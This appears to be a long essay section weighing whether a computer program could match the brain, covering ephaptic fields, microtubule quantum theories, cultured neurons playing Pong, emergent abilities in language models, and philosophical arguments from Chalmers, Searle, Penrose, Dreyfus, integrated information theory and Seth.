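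Pinotsis and Miller (2026), in *Ephaptic coupling can explain variability in neural activity*, extended the analysis to single trials. They report that the field explains some of the variation in brain activity between repetitions of the same task, and that the coupling was stronger when the activity varied more. MIT News' *Electric fields help guide neural activity, even from moment to moment* compares the neurons to citizens and the field to a government they elected. But Pinotsis and Miller again calculated the field from existing recordings. Nobody has cancelled the field in a monkey's cortex to test whether the monkey still remembers the dot's location.

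In 2006 Lisa Marshall and colleagues applied slowly varying currents to the scalps of sleeping volunteers, who then remembered more of the word pairs they had learned the evening before. This shows that an externally applied electric field can influence memory, but not that the brain's own fields do.

### What it would take to compute the fields

The physics of these fields is well understood, and simple models can include them. *Ephaptic entrainment in hybrid neuronal model* (Cunha, Corso and colleagues, 2022) adds a field to a type of integrate-and-fire neuron. Rebollo's group reproduced its own results with a model that represents each half of the slice as just two populations of neurons, one excitatory and one inhibitory.

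A program could track the field across a whole brain in the same 1.2 billion small cubes it uses for neuromodulators. Suppose each update takes 100 FLOPs per cube, plus 10 for each of 1e11 neurons to add the neuron's contribution to the field and apply the field's effect to the neuron. At 100 updates per second, enough for the slow fields that matter most, this takes about 1e14 FLOP/s. At 1,000 updates per second, it takes about 1e15. The higher figure could double Carlsmith's central estimate, but would add only 1% to the top of his range.

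The figure would be far higher if the exact shape of each cell mattered. To model that shape, Jæger and Tveito (2026), in *Extracellular stimulation and ephaptic coupling of neurons*, divide the inside of the cell, its membrane and the space around it into small elements and solve for them all together. Fine structure sometimes matters. In the simulations of *Sometimes extracellular recordings fail for good reasons*, two Purkinje cells synchronised through the field only if their sodium channels were clustered at the start of the axon. But once researchers have used a detailed model to find what the field does to a type of cell, a program can usually apply that effect with a few operations, as it can for a gap junction.

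### Quantum effects in microtubules

Microtubules are hollow tubes of the protein tubulin that stiffen cells and serve as tracks for moving material inside them. In the 1990s the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that tubulins in neurons can be in a superposition, a quantum state that combines two configurations at once, and that many tubulins together act as a quantum computer. In their theory, gravity makes the superposition collapse after a time that depends on the mass involved, and each collapse is a moment of experience. They linked these moments to the brain's gamma rhythm, which would require superpositions to last about 25 milliseconds. Penrose was looking for a process that no computer can imitate because he believes Gödel's theorem shows that human understanding is such a process.

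A superposition quickly stops behaving as a single quantum state when its two configurations affect a passing ion or water molecule differently, a process called decoherence. In 1999 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that this would take about 1e-13 seconds in a microtubule, 250 billion times less than the required 25 milliseconds. Hameroff and two colleagues replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed a different arrangement from the one in their theory. Their own calculation gave 1e-5 to 1e-4 seconds, still at least 250 times too short, though they suggested that structures in the cell might protect the superposition for longer.

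Recent experiments have looked for a link between microtubules and anaesthesia. In 2024 Michael Wiest's group at Wellesley College gave rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, and then the anaesthetic gas isoflurane. The treated rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex that turns them upright, which suggests microtubules are involved in how the gas works. But neurons rely on microtubules for transport and structure, so the drug could have changed their response by affecting those functions, without any quantum effect. The experiment didn't measure any quantum state.

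In 2018, Na Li and colleagues reported that anaesthetising mice with xenon took concentrations about 40% higher for two isotopes whose nuclei have spin, a quantum property, than for two without it. This result is harder to explain with ordinary chemistry, because xenon's isotopes are chemically almost identical. Even if it holds up, spin might only change the rate of some chemical reaction, which a simulation could represent by adjusting a single number.

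If every neuron contained a real quantum computer, simulating the brain on an ordinary computer could be infeasible. Simulating n quantum bits can require tracking 2^n numbers, which for 300 bits is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A quantum computer could do it more easily, but if Penrose is right that the collapse of the quantum state can't be computed, no program could fully simulate the neurons on any machine. His proposal, if correct, would undermine the FLOP/s estimates more than any other in this section, but it has the weakest experimental support.

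### Neurons in a dish

If living tissue has some special ability to learn, a small piece of it might show this. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, connected cultured neurons to a simplified version of the video game *Pong*, in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball. Most of them worked at or with Cortical Labs, a Melbourne company. Their system, DishBrain, held about a million cells on a chip covered with electrodes, according to the ethics paper *Playing Brains*. Some cultures came from mouse embryos and others from human stem cells.

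Eight electrodes stimulated the cells in a pattern that indicated where the ball was. Activity in one part of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in another moved it down. The cells received a brief, regular signal after a hit and four seconds of unpredictable stimulation after a miss. The researchers, who included Karl Friston, chose this feedback because of the free energy principle, a theory associated with him. According to this theory, living systems act to make their input less surprising.

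The main comparison covered 399 sessions, each lasting 20 minutes:

| What controlled the paddle | Sessions | Independent samples |
|---|---|---|
| Human neurons | 138 | 11 cultures |
| Mouse neurons | 101 | 9 cultures |
| Neurons with no information about the ball | 42 | 20 cultures |
| Chips with liquid but no cells | 80 | 6 chips |
| Random noise in a computer | 38 | 3 random seeds |

Only the neurons that received information about the ball improved between the first 5 minutes and the last 15, when they hit the ball more times in a row than every control group. The human cells started out worse than the empty chips, so part of their improvement only brought them up to the chips' level. Sessions with the same culture aren't independent, so the number of cultures (20) is a better measure of sample size than the number of sessions (239).

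A second experiment, with 486 sessions, tested the effect of the feedback. Cultures that received the usual signals improved, but those that received silence after a hit or a miss didn't, and neither did those for which the ball bounced back after a miss. This is good evidence that the feedback matters. However, no condition gave the cells the same unpredictable bursts at times unrelated to their misses, which would have tested more directly whether the cells learned from the consequences of their actions.

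The word "sentience" in the title caused more argument than the results did. Kagan and colleagues define it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. By that definition, a thermostat that adjusts itself to a room might be sentient. Most people use the word for the ability to feel, which the experiment did not test. In 2023 Fuat Balcı and a large group of other neuroscientists published a response in the same journal, *Neuron*, objecting to the claims of both intelligence and sentience. Kagan's group defended its wording as a matter of definition.

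*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025) found that the cultures did better at *Pong* than several standard deep-learning programs given the same small amount of play. Those programs are known for needing a lot of practice, so they are easy to beat after so little play, but the result fits the evidence that people need far fewer examples than AI does. In early 2026, a team at the University of California, Santa Cruz reported training organoids, small balls of mouse brain tissue, to balance a simulated pole. The organoids met the team's standard in about 46% of training cycles when the feedback adapted to their performance, compared with under 5% when it was random, but they lost the skill after a rest.

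Kagan's paper suggests that living neurons have an advantage because no artificial system can match their "third-order complexity", meaning that a component has at least three changing internal quantities. That may be true of a single electronic part, but a program can track any number of quantities, and the Hodgkin-Huxley model has four. Simulating a million neurons with Izhikevich's model takes 1.3e10 FLOP/s, about a ten-thousandth of what a V100 can do. A few lines of code can play *Pong* perfectly. The cultures may use a learning rule that nobody has identified, and finding it would be valuable, but nothing about their performance suggests that a computer couldn't follow the same rule.

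### Abilities that appear in larger language models

Artificial networks also develop abilities that nobody programmed. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected cases in which language models seemed to gain an ability suddenly as they grew. They called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a set of short arithmetic problems, for example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply only at 13 billion parameters and about 2e22 training FLOPs.

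Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit number and gets each digit right with probability p. If the test gives credit only for a perfect answer, the expected score is:

*Score = p⁵*

If a model has probability p of getting each part of a five-part answer right, and only fully correct answers count, then raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.99 raises its score from 3% to 33% to 95%, so gradual improvement can look like a sudden jump. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's arithmetic scores improved smoothly. They also found that over 92% of the reported jumps on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, occurred under two scoring methods, one of which requires an exact match. They produced apparent jumps in image-recognition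 networks too, by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

This explains many of the jumps, but perhaps not all. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their predictions reached a certain quality. Their performance then rose, even when the scoring gave partial credit. A sudden rise in perfect answers can also matter in practice whatever its cause, because a program with one wrong character may not run.

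Work since 2025 has moved away from treating sudden jumps in ability as either real or illusory. Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained the same small networks many times from different random starting points. On some tasks, the networks either learned the skill or didn't, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually with network size, so someone who trained only one network of each size could see a sudden jump. David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell (2025) argue that a surprising rise in a score isn't enough to justify the word "emergence", and that researchers should look inside the network for a new and simpler way of organising what it has learned.

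All of this is weak emergence, even when the change is abrupt, because the models' abilities follow from their parameters and ordinary arithmetic. The language models that proved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam contest ran on chips that engineers design to keep stray fields in one wire from disturbing the next. The models contain no microtubules and don't need brain rhythms to coordinate their parts. So proving difficult theorems and writing software don't require these properties of neural tissue, although the brain may use some of them to do the same work. It is less clear whether abilities that machines still lack, such as learning a new job from a few examples, require them, but so far machines seem more likely to need a new algorithm than a different material.

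## Arguments over whether the right algorithm is enough

People who doubt that the right program is enough disagree about what a machine running it would lack. Some argue only that it would not understand anything or be conscious. If they are right, the FLOP/s estimates for task performance still hold. Others claim that people can do things that no program can, and a machine running a program could disprove this claim by doing those things.

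### Functionalism and multiple realizability

Functionalists define mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of. On their view, pain is the state that injury normally causes and that makes a creature wince and want the feeling to stop. *On Multiple Realization* (Blog of the APA, 2017) points out that this view doesn't require a soul or any other non-physical substance.

In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam used this idea against the theory that pain is a particular brain state. An octopus can probably feel pain, though its nervous system is very different from ours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* states the general claim that many distinct physical kinds can realise a single mental kind. If that is true of pain, pain can't be identical to one kind of brain state.

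Computational functionalists go further and claim that the functions that matter are computations, so running the right program is enough for a mind. Octopuses are weak evidence for this, because their brains, like ours, consist of living neurons. In 1999, William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale also objected to the comparison with animals, arguing that we describe pain loosely enough for an octopus and a person to share it but describe their brains in fine detail. If we described pain and brains at the same level of detail, the two species might share both or differ in both, depending on the level.

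### Replacing neurons one at a time

A thought experiment gives more direct support to the idea that silicon could have a mind. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), starts by defining a system's functional organisation. This consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each state depends on earlier states and on inputs. He argues that any system with the same fine-grained organisation as a conscious brain has the same experiences:

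1. Suppose a silicon machine has the same organisation as a conscious person but no experience.
2. Engineers could in principle turn the person into the machine by replacing one neuron after another with a chip that does the same job.
3. The person's experience would then either vanish suddenly at some step or fade gradually.
4. It is very unlikely to vanish suddenly, because replacing a single neuron would have to switch off a whole field of experience.
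5. It is very unlikely to fade gradually, because someone halfway through would be conscious and rational but completely wrong about their own experience.
6. So the machine very probably has experiences after all.

Chalmers illustrates the fifth step with Joe, who is halfway through the replacement and watching a basketball game. Joe's brain works as it always did, so he describes the players' uniforms as bright red and yellow, but he sees only pale pink and murky brown. He is attentive and sensible but wrong about nearly everything he experiences.

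Chalmers thinks another version of the argument is stronger. Suppose the silicon machine sees blue where the person sees red. If engineers replace the brain in ten stages, the colour must change between at least two neighbouring stages by enough that a person would normally notice. The engineers could install a silicon version of the tenth of the brain replaced between those stages beside the original, with a switch to choose between them. Flipping the switch back and forth would change the colour the person sees, but the person would never notice because the brain's organisation stays the same.

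Chalmers presents this as a plausibility argument, not a proof. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), cites the philosopher Ned Block's objection that the argument begs the question. If consciousness depends on the material, replacing the material would change the person's experience, whether or not the person noticed. Chalmers relies on rational people usually being right about their own experiences, but the evidence for that comes only from people whose brains are made entirely of neurons. He can reply that his opponents still have to accept that someone like Joe could exist, which is a real weakness in their position.

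None of this matters for task performance, because if every chip does what the neuron it replaced did, the person behaves as before, whatever happens to their experience. The argument also gives no reason to think that a chatbot is conscious, because a language model is organised quite differently from a brain, even if it gives the same answers as a person.

### Could a chip do everything a neuron does?

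The philosopher Rosa Cao, in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), disputes the step in which engineers replace neurons with chips. Evolution has combined a neuron's signalling and learning with the processes that keep the cell alive. ATP, for example, supplies a cell's energy but also carries signals between cells. Each additional job a part has to do reduces the range of materials that could replace it.

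One of Cao's examples is nitric oxide, a gas that neurons use as a signal. It passes through cell membranes, so it can act almost anywhere in a neuron. Seth concludes that a silicon replacement would need to detect it in more places than is feasible.

This is a serious problem for a single chip surrounded by living cells. It is less serious once chips have replaced the neighbouring cells too, because Chalmers allows the engineers to remove the chemical sensors between chips and use digital connections. A program could then divide the brain into small cubes and track the gas in each, as it could for neuromodulators. With cubes a hundredth of a millimetre across, 200 updates per second and 10 FLOPs per update, this would take 2.4e15 FLOP/s, which is a lot for one gas but within Carlsmith's range for the whole brain.

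The effects of such chemicals on cells may be harder to compute than their spread. Cao points out that simulating even one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a huge amount of computation. A program needs that much detail only if no simpler rule predicts what the cell will do, and biologists don't yet know how often such a rule exists.

Cao doubts that anything but a brain could have a brain's organisation. She doesn't reject Chalmers's principle, which allows for this possibility, as Mogensen also notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*. She is agnostic or even optimistic about reproducing narrow abilities in other materials, because fewer of the brain's functions matter for those abilities. Her objection therefore applies much more to copying a whole mind than to building a machine that proves theorems.

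### Searle's Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle, in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), imagined himself locked in a room with a stock of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The rules tell him which symbols to pass back, and he can follow them by looking only at the symbols' shapes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of them. Searle argues that a computer running the same program doesn't understand Chinese either, because it has nothing he lacks. He concludes that manipulating symbols by their shape can't be enough for understanding.

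The most common reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that Searle is only one part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese, just as a brain can understand Chinese although no single neuron does. Searle answers that if he memorised the rulebook and did all the work in his head, he would contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

This answer assumes that a person understands everything that goes on inside their head, which defenders of the reply deny. It also relies on our picture of a man consulting a book, which misleads us about scale. Mistral Large 4 takes about 1e11 FLOPs to produce one token. If Searle did one of these operations every ten seconds without sleeping, each token would take him about 31,000 years. Speed may make no difference in principle, but we have little reason to trust our intuitions about a process so far from anything we have seen.

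Other critics proposed a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaced the program with a man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and said that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. So he would not accept even a perfect emulation of a brain as proof of understanding. Chalmers responds that it would be no more surprising for such a system to produce a mind than it is for 100 billion neurons to produce one, as they do in the brain.

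Searle also pointed out that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and asked why a simulation of understanding should understand anything. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* answered that a simulated calculator does add numbers. Both examples are correct, because a simulation of a computation is itself a computation, whereas a simulation of rain isn't rain. Searle's comparison therefore doesn't show whether understanding is more like computation or more like rain.

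Whether a machine understands its work doesn't matter for task performance, because a correct proof is correct even if the machine that wrote it doesn't understand it. Searle agrees that a program could in principle answer exactly as a native speaker does, but he denies that the program would be enough for understanding. He doesn't think that a mind has to be made of neurons. He says that a machine with the same causal powers as a brain could think, and that experiments would have to determine whether other chemistry could provide those powers.

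### Gödel's theorem and mathematical ability

Penrose, like the philosopher John Lucas before him, claims that human mathematicians can do something no program can. Both base this claim on a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules precise enough for a computer to list everything that follows from them.

Gödel showed how to write an arithmetical sentence G, for any formal system F that covers basic arithmetic and never contradicts itself, that is true exactly when F does not prove it. If F proved G, it could also prove that it had done so. That would amount to proving that G is false, and F would contradict itself. So F can't prove G, which means G is true.

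In 1961 Lucas used this to argue that minds aren't machines:

1. Suppose some program F produces exactly the mathematical truths that a certain person can recognise.
2. The person can follow Gödel's reasoning and recognise that G is true.
3. F can't prove G.
4. So F doesn't match the person after all, and neither does any other program.

The second step is the weak one, because Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if* F is consistent, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To recognise that G is true, the person would have to know that F is consistent. But if F describes everything a mathematician's brain can do, it is enormously complicated, and nobody may be able to tell whether it contains a contradiction. Putnam had already made this objection in 1960.

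In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose replied that mathematicians correct their mistakes and can know that their settled methods are reliable. Someone who believed "I am F" could then conclude that F is reliable and derive a contradiction. Chalmers answered in a review that a reasoner certain of its own reliability runs into a contradiction even without assuming that it is a program. The contradiction is therefore a reason to doubt that certainty. Mathematicians have grounds for doubt, since Gottlob Frege trusted his axioms until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902.

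Penrose claims that people can do mathematics that no program can, so programs' mathematical performance is relevant. A program's proofs of all 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam contest don't refute him, because his argument allows a program to prove any number of ordinary theorems. But programs can also do what Lucas thought they couldn't. A program that assumes a formal system F is consistent can prove F's Gödel sentence G, just as a person does, although there is then a new sentence the program can't prove. Nobody has found a piece of mathematics that people can do and programs in principle can't, so there is no known ability of this kind for Penrose's proposed quantum effects in microtubules to explain.

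### Dreyfus on skill and the body

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus objected that people handle everyday situations intelligently because they see what matters without working through a list of facts. Someone who walks into a restaurant knows to wait for a table and to ignore the colour of the ceiling. Each rule written to capture this needs further rules about when it applies, and those need rules as well. Dreyfus thought that people avoid this problem because their bodies and needs make some things matter to them and others not.

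The AI programs of the time followed explicit rules and did badly outside small artificial settings, as Dreyfus had predicted. He was less successful with chess. In 1965 he mocked the poor play of chess programs, and two years later one beat him. After the chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, he could fairly answer that chess is a closed world where the rules determine what is relevant.

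Understanding ordinary language often takes knowledge that the text doesn't state. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", a reader has to know something about objects and containers to tell what "it" means. Researchers collected 273 such puzzles as a test of common sense, and in 2019 a trained language model solved about 90% of them without being given rules about objects like suitcases.

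Neural networks learn from examples, so Dreyfus's objection to explicit rules doesn't apply to them. He accepted this in the 1992 edition of his book, but doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it had a humanlike body and needs. Language models have since learned much common sense without either. The best defence of Dreyfus is that they learned it from text written by people with bodies, so they may depend indirectly on bodily experience.

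Dreyfus made a claim about what machines can do, and the results so far are mixed. He was wrong that a machine needs a body to hold a sensible conversation or write software. He may still be right about physical work, at which robots lag behind people. If robots learn that work by practising with their own bodies, he will have been right that bodies matter. Even then, he would be wrong if he thought this ruled out a program, because a program can control a body.

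### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004, makes consciousness depend on physical wiring. Tononi starts from features of experience, such as its unity, and works out what a physical system would need to have them. His measure, phi, is roughly the amount of influence over its own past and future states that a system loses if you cut it at its weakest point.

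A network in which signals run only from input to output has a phi of zero, because its last layer has no effect on its first and you can cut between them without removing any influence in that direction. A network with loops can have a high phi, whatever it is made of. Phi depends on how the physical parts affect one another, so running a program that describes loops isn't enough to give a computer a high phi. The transistors in an ordinary processor affect one another only in small groups, whichever program is running.

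In 2024 Graham Findlay and colleagues compared a small network of logic units with a simple computer programmed to imitate it. The two behaved identically, but by the theory's measure the network was one integrated system, while the computer broke up into many tiny ones. If the theory is correct, a perfect emulation of a brain on an ordinary computer would do everything the person did but have almost no experience. A machine with an artificial part for each neuron, wired together like a brain, might be conscious. Seth notes that, on this theory, conventional AI isn't on a path to consciousness, but there is nothing special about life.

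Adrien Doerig and colleagues raised a strong objection in 2019. For any network with loops, an engineer can build one without loops that gives the same outputs over a limited time. The two would give identical reports about their experiences, yet under the theory only the one with loops is conscious, so no experiment that relies on reports could confirm the difference. Supporters answer that scientists should test the theory on healthy human brains, where reports are trustworthy, and then extend it to other systems. Science often works this way, but the extension to computers is only as reliable as the theory, and a large experiment published in 2025 failed to find some of the sustained brain activity that the theory predicted.

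Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, pointed out in 2014 that a simple grid of logic gates that does nothing intelligent could have a higher phi than a human brain. Tononi accepted this and said that such a grid would be conscious. Supporters of the theory regard intelligence and consciousness as separate, so they have little reason to deny that machines could reach human-level ability.

### Biological naturalism

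Searle called his view biological naturalism. Seth uses the name for the claim that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He separates this claim from his case against computational functionalism. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that the separation matters because computational functionalism is about what is sufficient for consciousness, while biological naturalism is about what is necessary. If computational functionalism is false, digital AI is very probably not conscious, even if consciousness doesn't require life.

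Seth begins his case against computational functionalism with the difference between brains and computers. Engineers design computers so that the same software runs on different hardware, but there was no evolutionary pressure to keep a brain's activity separate from its material. Some spikes, for example, appear to protect neurons from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. Brains also use continuous and random processes, which a digital computer can only approximate.

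A conventional computer uses energy to keep every 1 a 1 and every 0 a 0, so that a program gives the same result on any machine. He also argues that brains are too energy-efficient to work that way, so any computations they perform are probably inseparable from the tissue that performs them.

One of his own examples shows that a system can depend on its material without being able to do anything other hardware can't. The engineer Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to configure chips for various jobs, and some of the resulting designs worked only with a particular physical layout or at a particular room temperature. But the best known of them only distinguished two musical tones, which any computer can do with a few lines of code. Similarly, the brain may do a task in a way that depends on neurons even if the task can be done without them.

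Seth's positive case for life has roughly these steps:

1. The brain perceives by predicting its sensory signals and correcting the errors.
2. Its most basic predictions are about the body, and it uses them to keep the body alive. This explains why emotions feel good or bad.
3. The work of staying alive continues down to single cells, which constantly rebuild themselves.
4. So the processes behind experience are inseparable from life.

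The last two steps are much less secure than the first two. A cell's effort to stay alive may make the brain's predictions possible without helping to make them conscious. A robot could also predict and regulate its own temperature and battery charge. Mark Solms, a neuroscientist who shares Seth's emphasis on prediction and survival, disagrees with him about whether an artificial system that used prediction similarly would be conscious, according to *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025). In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems.

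Seth can answer that a robot doesn't rebuild its own parts as a cell does. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) develops this answer in response to the suggestion that training "grows" an AI system much as an animal grows. Training only adjusts numbers on a fixed chip to meet a target that someone else chose, whereas an embryo builds its own body. This difference is real, but a further argument is needed to show that experience depends on it. Animals didn't choose their own drives either, since evolution shaped them.

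Block has defended a related "meat hypothesis", according to *From cacophony to hierarchy*. He distinguishes the role a mechanism plays in a computation from the biological mechanism that fills the role, and suggests that consciousness may depend on the mechanism. AI has a better claim to consciousness than simple animals do if roles matter most, but a weaker one if mechanisms do. *Diverse Intelligence*, another reply to Seth, takes the opposite view, that it is very unlikely anyone can set convincing limits on what conscious systems can be made of.

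Seth mainly argues that digital AI will not be conscious, though he says his case "may well be wrong in the details, or wrong altogether". He writes that intelligence is about what a system does, so a good enough simulation of an intelligent process may count as intelligent. He leaves open the possibility that some forms of intelligence depend on living tissue in ways that no computer can adequately simulate, but he gives no example of a task that only living tissue could do.

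### A program is enough, but not this one

Some prominent critics of today's AI accept that a program could match human intelligence. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta before leaving in 2025 to start his own company, still maintained in 2026 that language models won't reach human level. He thinks AI needs to learn how the world works from video and other sensory data, predict the consequences of its actions and use those predictions to plan. The system he proposes would predict the important features of a scene, ignore details such as the movement of each leaf, and run on ordinary computer chips.

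One of his arguments is about errors that build up. If each token has a probability *e* of taking an answer irrecoverably off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is:

*P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ*

If a model gets one token in a thousand wrong, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 10,000-token answer has about a 1 in 22,000 chance. But these figures apply only if the model can't notice and repair its mistakes. The LEAP system used 28 million tokens to prove the 12 Putnam problems, with a proof checker to catch its errors, so the argument fails for tasks where the work can be checked. It is stronger for tasks with no reliable check, such as deciding which research idea to pursue.

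LeCun's claim is about what language models can do, so better ones could refute it. His point about learning has some support, since children learn from far less text than language models need. If he is right, estimates of the compute needed to run human-level AI may still hold, but forecasts that extend the training trends of language models could be too high or too low, because nobody knows how much computation the better algorithm would need.

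### What researchers and philosophers believe

No one has done a good survey on whether the right program could do everything people do. The closest evidence is a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined estimate was a 50% chance that machines will outperform people at every task by 2047, if science continues without major disruption. Few people could give that answer if they thought such ability depended on living tissue.

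In a survey of researchers that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in 2025, 76% of 475 respondents thought scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce human-level general intelligence. They answered before the strongest results of 2026, and some may have changed their minds since.

Philosophers disagree much more about consciousness. David Bourget and Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2020, and the results below count both those who accepted a view and those who leaned towards it.

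| View | Share of philosophers |
|---|---|
| Functionalism about consciousness | 33% |
| Dualism about consciousness | 22% |
| Consciousness is identical to brain states | 13% |
| The Chinese Room doesn't understand Chinese | 67% |
| The Chinese Room understands Chinese | 18% |
| Some future AI systems will be conscious | 39% |
| Some current AI systems are conscious | 3% |

Functionalism was the most popular of these theories of consciousness, but only a third of philosophers favoured it, and most sided with Searle about the Chinese room. The survey also predates ChatGPT. AI researchers seem more willing to expect conscious machines. In a 2024 survey of 582 of them, the median estimate was a 25% chance that an AI system will have subjective experience by 2034 and a 70% chance by 2100. However, they are experts in building AI systems, and nobody has a reliable test for whether one is conscious.
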